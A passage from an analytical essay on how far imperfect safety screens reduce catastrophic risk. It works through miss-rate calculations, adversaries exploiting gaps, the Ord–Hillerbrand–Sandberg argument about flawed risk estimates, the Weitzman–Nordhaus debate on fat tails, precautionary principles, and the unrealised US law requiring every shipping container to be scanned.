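|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | No screen | 100% | 1% | 100 times the benefit |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 0.19% | about 520 times the benefit |
| 99% | 90% | 11% | 0.11% | about 910 times the benefit |
| 99% | 99% | 2% | 0.02% | about 5,000 times the benefit |

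Raising coverage alone from 90% to 99% leaves more than half of the risk, because the tests still miss a tenth of the flaws they examine. False alarms barely change these figures. If the 90% screen wrongly flagged a tenth of safe products, q would rise only to 0.21%.

The benefit B depends on the alternatives. Suppose that releasing the product is worth $1 billion, and that three more months of testing would cost $250 million and raise both coverage and sensitivity from 90% to 99%. If a flaw would cost $100 billion, the expected loss from releasing now is $192 million. Releasing now is then better than abandoning the product, and also better than more testing, which would reduce the expected loss by only about $171 million. If a flaw would cost $200 billion, releasing now is still better than abandoning the product, but more testing is best because it would reduce the expected loss by $343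 million, so a company that compared release only with abandonment would release too early.

Waiting has risks of its own. Patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions while British officials waited for a better test.

The 1% prior is the least certain number in the calculation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. It argues that decision-makers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This justifies using an uncertain prior, but not relying on a single one. With a prior of 10%, the 90% screen leaves a 2.1% chance of a flaw, and going ahead is justified only if the loss is less than about 48 times the benefit.

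### An adversary picks the gap

The calculation assumes that the hazard is no more likely to be in the untested 10% than anywhere else. An adversary who knows about the gap will exploit it, just as an informed buyer will order DNA from a supplier that does not screen. If half of all adversaries know about the gap, the 90% screen misses about 60% of all adversaries, and a clean result lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.6%. If they all know about it, the risk stays at 1% after a clean result.

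The rule still works if q is calculated for the route that a well-informed adversary would choose. Inspectors can also lower q without examining more by drawing a new random 90% each time. The adversary then has no lasting gap to find, and the 81% chance of detection applies to everyone.

Randomising inspections helps only when inspectors could reach every route. It can't cover a DNA supplier that refuses to screen or a way of misusing an AI system that no tester has thought of. In those cases, a clean result can support going ahead only if something else, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work, makes the gap hard to exploit.

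### A single miss is enough

Sampling the plutonium cans works well only because a state has to empty several of them. Some people conclude that only full coverage is worthwhile when a single miss would be disastrous.

Checking half of the places where a single bomb could be hidden halves the chance of overlooking it, which is worth a great deal if the bomb would destroy a city. A small sample gives much less assurance than a full search, but each extra check removes as much risk as the one before.

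The objection is stronger when a screen faces many hazards. Against ten independent attempts, a screen with 90% coverage and 90% sensitivity stops all ten only 12% of the time. With both at 99%, it stops all ten 82% of the time. A country facing repeated attempts therefore needs a much better screen than a company worried about one unlikely flaw.

### Repeated tests share the same blind spot

If a test has 90% sensitivity and its errors are independent, running it twice cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%. But suppose 5% of flaws are of a kind the test can never detect. The first run still misses 10%, the second brings this down to 5.3%, and no number of further runs can bring it below 5%.

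The remedy is to add a different kind of test. A second method with 90% sensitivity and unrelated weaknesses would reduce the miss rate from 10% to 1%. Testers can use positive controls to check whether the weaknesses are unrelated. If each method misses 10 of 100 controls, they should have only about one miss in common by chance. If they have six in common, they share a weakness, and the second method adds much less than it seems to.

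A separate team should prepare the controls, because the people who designed the tests might overlook the same dangers in both.

### An irrecoverable loss cannot be averaged

A blood service that issues 1.7 million donations a year can plan around its expected losses, because good and bad luck roughly even out over that many donations. But better luck in later decisions cannot offset a nuclear war or a pandemic that ends civilisation.

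Defenders of expected value reply that a 0.19% chance of disaster deserves the same weight whether a decision is made once or a thousand times. A one-off decision does still need some way of weighing probability against loss, but organisations seldom make only one such decision, and the risks accumulate. After 100 independent decisions with a 0.19% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 17%, compared with 2% if the risk each time is 0.02%.

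The rule therefore also needs a limit on total risk. If society would accept a 1% chance of disaster over 100 decisions, each decision could add only about 0.01%, half the risk that remains after the 99% screen. If ten companies each made ten of these decisions, each would see only a tenth of the total risk, so someone outside the companies would have to track the total.

### The estimate of sensitivity may be wrong

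All these calculations treat the 90% or 99% as known. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds about one in a million to the risk. The reader's estimate should then be about 1,000 times higher than the report's.

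Flaws are common enough to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats its interior. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

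The main example is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One safety study for an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State put the yearly risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter below 2 in a billion. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

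Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people on a planet that had merely been lucky would see the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the second term in the equation depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is when the argument fails.

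Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster if the argument failed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed its own justification. A physicist could reply that most conceivable mistakes in the argument would leave the Earth safe.

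The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of the collider's black-hole risk, has spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such a number is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is much larger than the number itself. A judge deciding whether to stop an experiment would do better to ask how many independent arguments support its safety.

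The collider study is a good model because it gives three arguments for safety, each covering the case where the one before it fails. Several theories predict that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If they were both stable and neutral, the fast-growing kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

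Critics object that doubts of this kind could be used to forbid any action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the equation to their own paper and find that, even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million.

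The same equation is easier to apply to a screen, because a worthless screen simply leaves the hazard as likely as it was before. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the screen with 99% coverage and sensitivity is worthless. Its miss rate is then

0.95 × 1.99% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%,

compared with about 2% if it works as claimed.

| Claimed coverage and sensitivity | Miss rate with no doubt | With a 2.5% chance that the screen is worthless | With a 5% chance |
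|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 19% | 21% | 23% |
| 99% each | 2% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 100% each | 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

Halving the doubt about whether the 99% screen works as claimed would reduce its miss rate more than raising its nominal detection rate to 100%. Most of the 90% screen's misses come from gaps and errors that its operators already know about, so they should deal with those first.

A single detected positive control shows that a screen can detect at least some hazards like that control. The remaining doubt is whether real hazards resemble the controls, and running hundreds more of the same controls won't settle that. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having a "red" team argue that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. For a screen, the red team would try to get a hazard past it.

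### Infinite losses and fat tails

When we multiply probability by loss, a 1% chance of losing a million lives counts the same as 10,000 certain deaths. Ord and colleagues note that risk-averse people would consider the gamble worse, but nobody in this debate considers it better. Expected loss is therefore a lower bound on how bad a risk is.

The method becomes problematic when the possible loss is enormous. In one version of the problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger can justify any demand by threatening a large enough disaster, however unlikely the threat. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem does not arise for AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But a good screen is supposed to make the probability tiny, so the problem may return after screening.

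Weitzman (2009) formalized the problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Suppose disasters come in sizes 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each size is 100 times less likely than the one before. If the smallest contributes one unit of expected loss, the rest contribute 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.11. If each size is only ten times less likely, every size contributes one unit, and the total grows without limit as larger sizes are included. A distribution in which very large events remain this likely has a fat tail.

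Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes deserve more probability than a normal distribution gives them, because an analyst who estimates the spread of possible outcomes from limited data can't rule out that the true spread is much wider. If the value of an extra dollar also rises without limit as people approach having nothing, a standard assumption in economics, the expected loss becomes infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. He called this the Dismal Theorem, and concluded that analysts who leave out extreme outcomes should have to explain why those outcomes don't matter.

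Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. If the loss from a killer asteroid were infinite, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect it even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000, but no society behaves this way. Nordhaus suggests treating near-total ruin as an extremely large but finite loss.

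He also examined whether real disasters have a fat enough tail. In a simplified version of the theorem, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if

α > k + 1,

where α measures how fast a dollar gains value as people get poorer, and k how fast the probability falls as disasters get worse. With α at 2, for example, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. At a value of 3, α would have to exceed 4, which he considers higher than people's actual aversion to risk.

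His data are less reassuring about the worst disasters. For falls in output of more than 70%, he estimates k at 2.36, with a wide margin of error, which lowers the limit on α to about 3.4. A country that collapses can also get aid from the rest of the world and trade with it, but in a global catastrophe there would be no outside help. Past recessions and wars are therefore a poor sample of the events that worry Weitzman.

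Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that the economists Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities an analyst should count. Both accept that the probability of the worst outcomes is unknown and probably very low. Weitzman would include them for that reason, and Nordhaus was inclined to leave them out. The same disagreement arises when a screen leaves a route unexamined, and more tests of the routes already on the list can't resolve it.

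Nordhaus offers a practical check. A city deciding how far from an earthquake fault to allow building can start with earthquakes that happen once a century, then include rarer ones. If the safe distance settles after a few steps, the rarest earthquakes don't control the decision. If it keeps growing, from 100 m to 200, 400 and 1,000 m, there may be no best distance. Someone relying on a screen can do the same by adding larger and less likely losses until the decision either stops changing or reverses.

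### Precaution against the worst case

Precautionary principles address cases where nobody can estimate the probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This modest version rules out using an incomplete screen as an excuse to do nothing, but it doesn't specify when officials should go ahead.

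Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require regulation of an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects these versions because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids every option. For example, a blood service could prevent all infections from transfusion by ending transfusions, but patients would bleed to death.

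Sunstein later defended a narrower version. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports precautions against catastrophic worst-case outcomes. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

The first two reasons correct mistakes in applying expected value. The third goes beyond expected value and is the most open to criticism. If regulators looked only at the worst case, they would pay for Nordhaus's $10 trillion asteroid defence. They would also be unable to decide when both options could end in catastrophe, as when a new vaccine might be dangerous but a pandemic is already spreading. The principle is most convincing when only one option risks a catastrophe and the precaution is fairly cheap.

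In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Three months of extra testing can be justified for this reason, but only if it is likely to produce information that could change the decision. The option is worth less if the decision can be reversed, as when a company can withdraw an AI service from its own computers. It is worth more when people can download the model, because the company can't recall their copies.

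### The law requiring every container to be scanned

After the attacks of September 2001, US officials feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in one of the millions of shipping containers that enter American ports each year. In 2007 Congress chose full coverage. The U.S. Code section *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* bars any container loaded at a foreign port from entering the country unless it has gone through an imaging machine and a radiation detector abroad. The requirement was to take effect by 1 July 2012.

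The law also lets the Department of Homeland Security postpone the deadline by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions apply. These conditions include too many false alarms, ports without room for the equipment, and serious disruption to trade. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2009 that the department already planned a blanket extension for all foreign ports.

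In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security waived the deadline for scanning all shipping containers. It had fought the law from the start, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, partly because the United States has no legal power over hundreds of foreign ports. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Secretary Jeh Johnson then granted a second two-year extension. In a leaked letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, the department called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and not the best use of money. A third waiver in 2016 moved the deadline to 2018.

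The requirement was still in the US Code in June 2025, but customs officers continue to choose containers by risk. GAO reported that year that the programme for examining high-risk containers abroad had staff at 61 ports, which handled 72% of US-bound cargo by volume. Staff there ask for scans only of containers they consider risky. Chirls reports in *Mid-term money-saver* that customs physically inspects 3% to 5% of all containers at American ports.

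In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated that full coverage would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years for equipment at all 453 foreign ports that load containers for the United States. Sending every container through the 121 busiest ports would reduce the cost to between $12 billion and $22 billion. Customs was spending about $1.3 billion over ten years to image the 5% of containers it considered high-risk, and it already checked every container for radiation on arrival.

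If a nuclear explosion in an American port would cost $1 trillion, scanning at all 453 ports would have to lower the chance of an explosion by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points over the decade to pay for itself. If there were only a 1% chance that anyone would try to send a bomb by container in that time, even a perfect system would cost more than it saved. With the same 1% chance but a loss of $10 trillion, the system would break even if it prevented 22% to 32% of attempts, which is much more plausible.

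CBO agrees that scanning every container would improve the chance of detecting a nuclear weapon shipped in one, but says the effect on nuclear smuggling as a whole is unclear. Smugglers could switch to trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft, and more container scanning would make those routes more attractive.

Imaging every container after it reached an American port would cost only $4 billion to $8 billion more than current practice and would need no foreign cooperation, but it would come too late if a bomb went off in the port before inspection.

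There is no good evidence that the law improved security, since its central requirement never took effect. Nobody has shown that it raised the chance of catching a weapon, though supporters could argue that it pressed the department to develop better scanning.

The failure of full scanning doesn't prove that the existing system works well. A bomb needs only one container, so if customs imaged a random 5% of containers, it would find the bomb only one time in 20. The system therefore depends on the radiation detectors and on how well officials identify risky containers. In 2025, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo worked, and that its goals for doing so had no measurable targets.

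The same gap was visible before the deadline. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) warned that customs had trouble defining performance measures for its container programmes, which would make it hard to tell whether full scanning increased security. A year later, GAO found that customs had done no cost-benefit analysis. In 2018, Congress asked for a review of new scanning technology. Its list of things to measure included false positives, delays and effects on the supply chain, but not the share of dangerous containers the machines detect.

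Customs could measure that share with positive controls, by sending containers with harmless imitations of a weapon through the ordinary system without telling the staff. As with test orders for DNA, if the screen caught all of 59 test containers, customs could say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. Those tests would cost very little compared with scanning 12 million containers a year, and they would show whether the existing screen was reliable enough for the kinds of weapon imitated.
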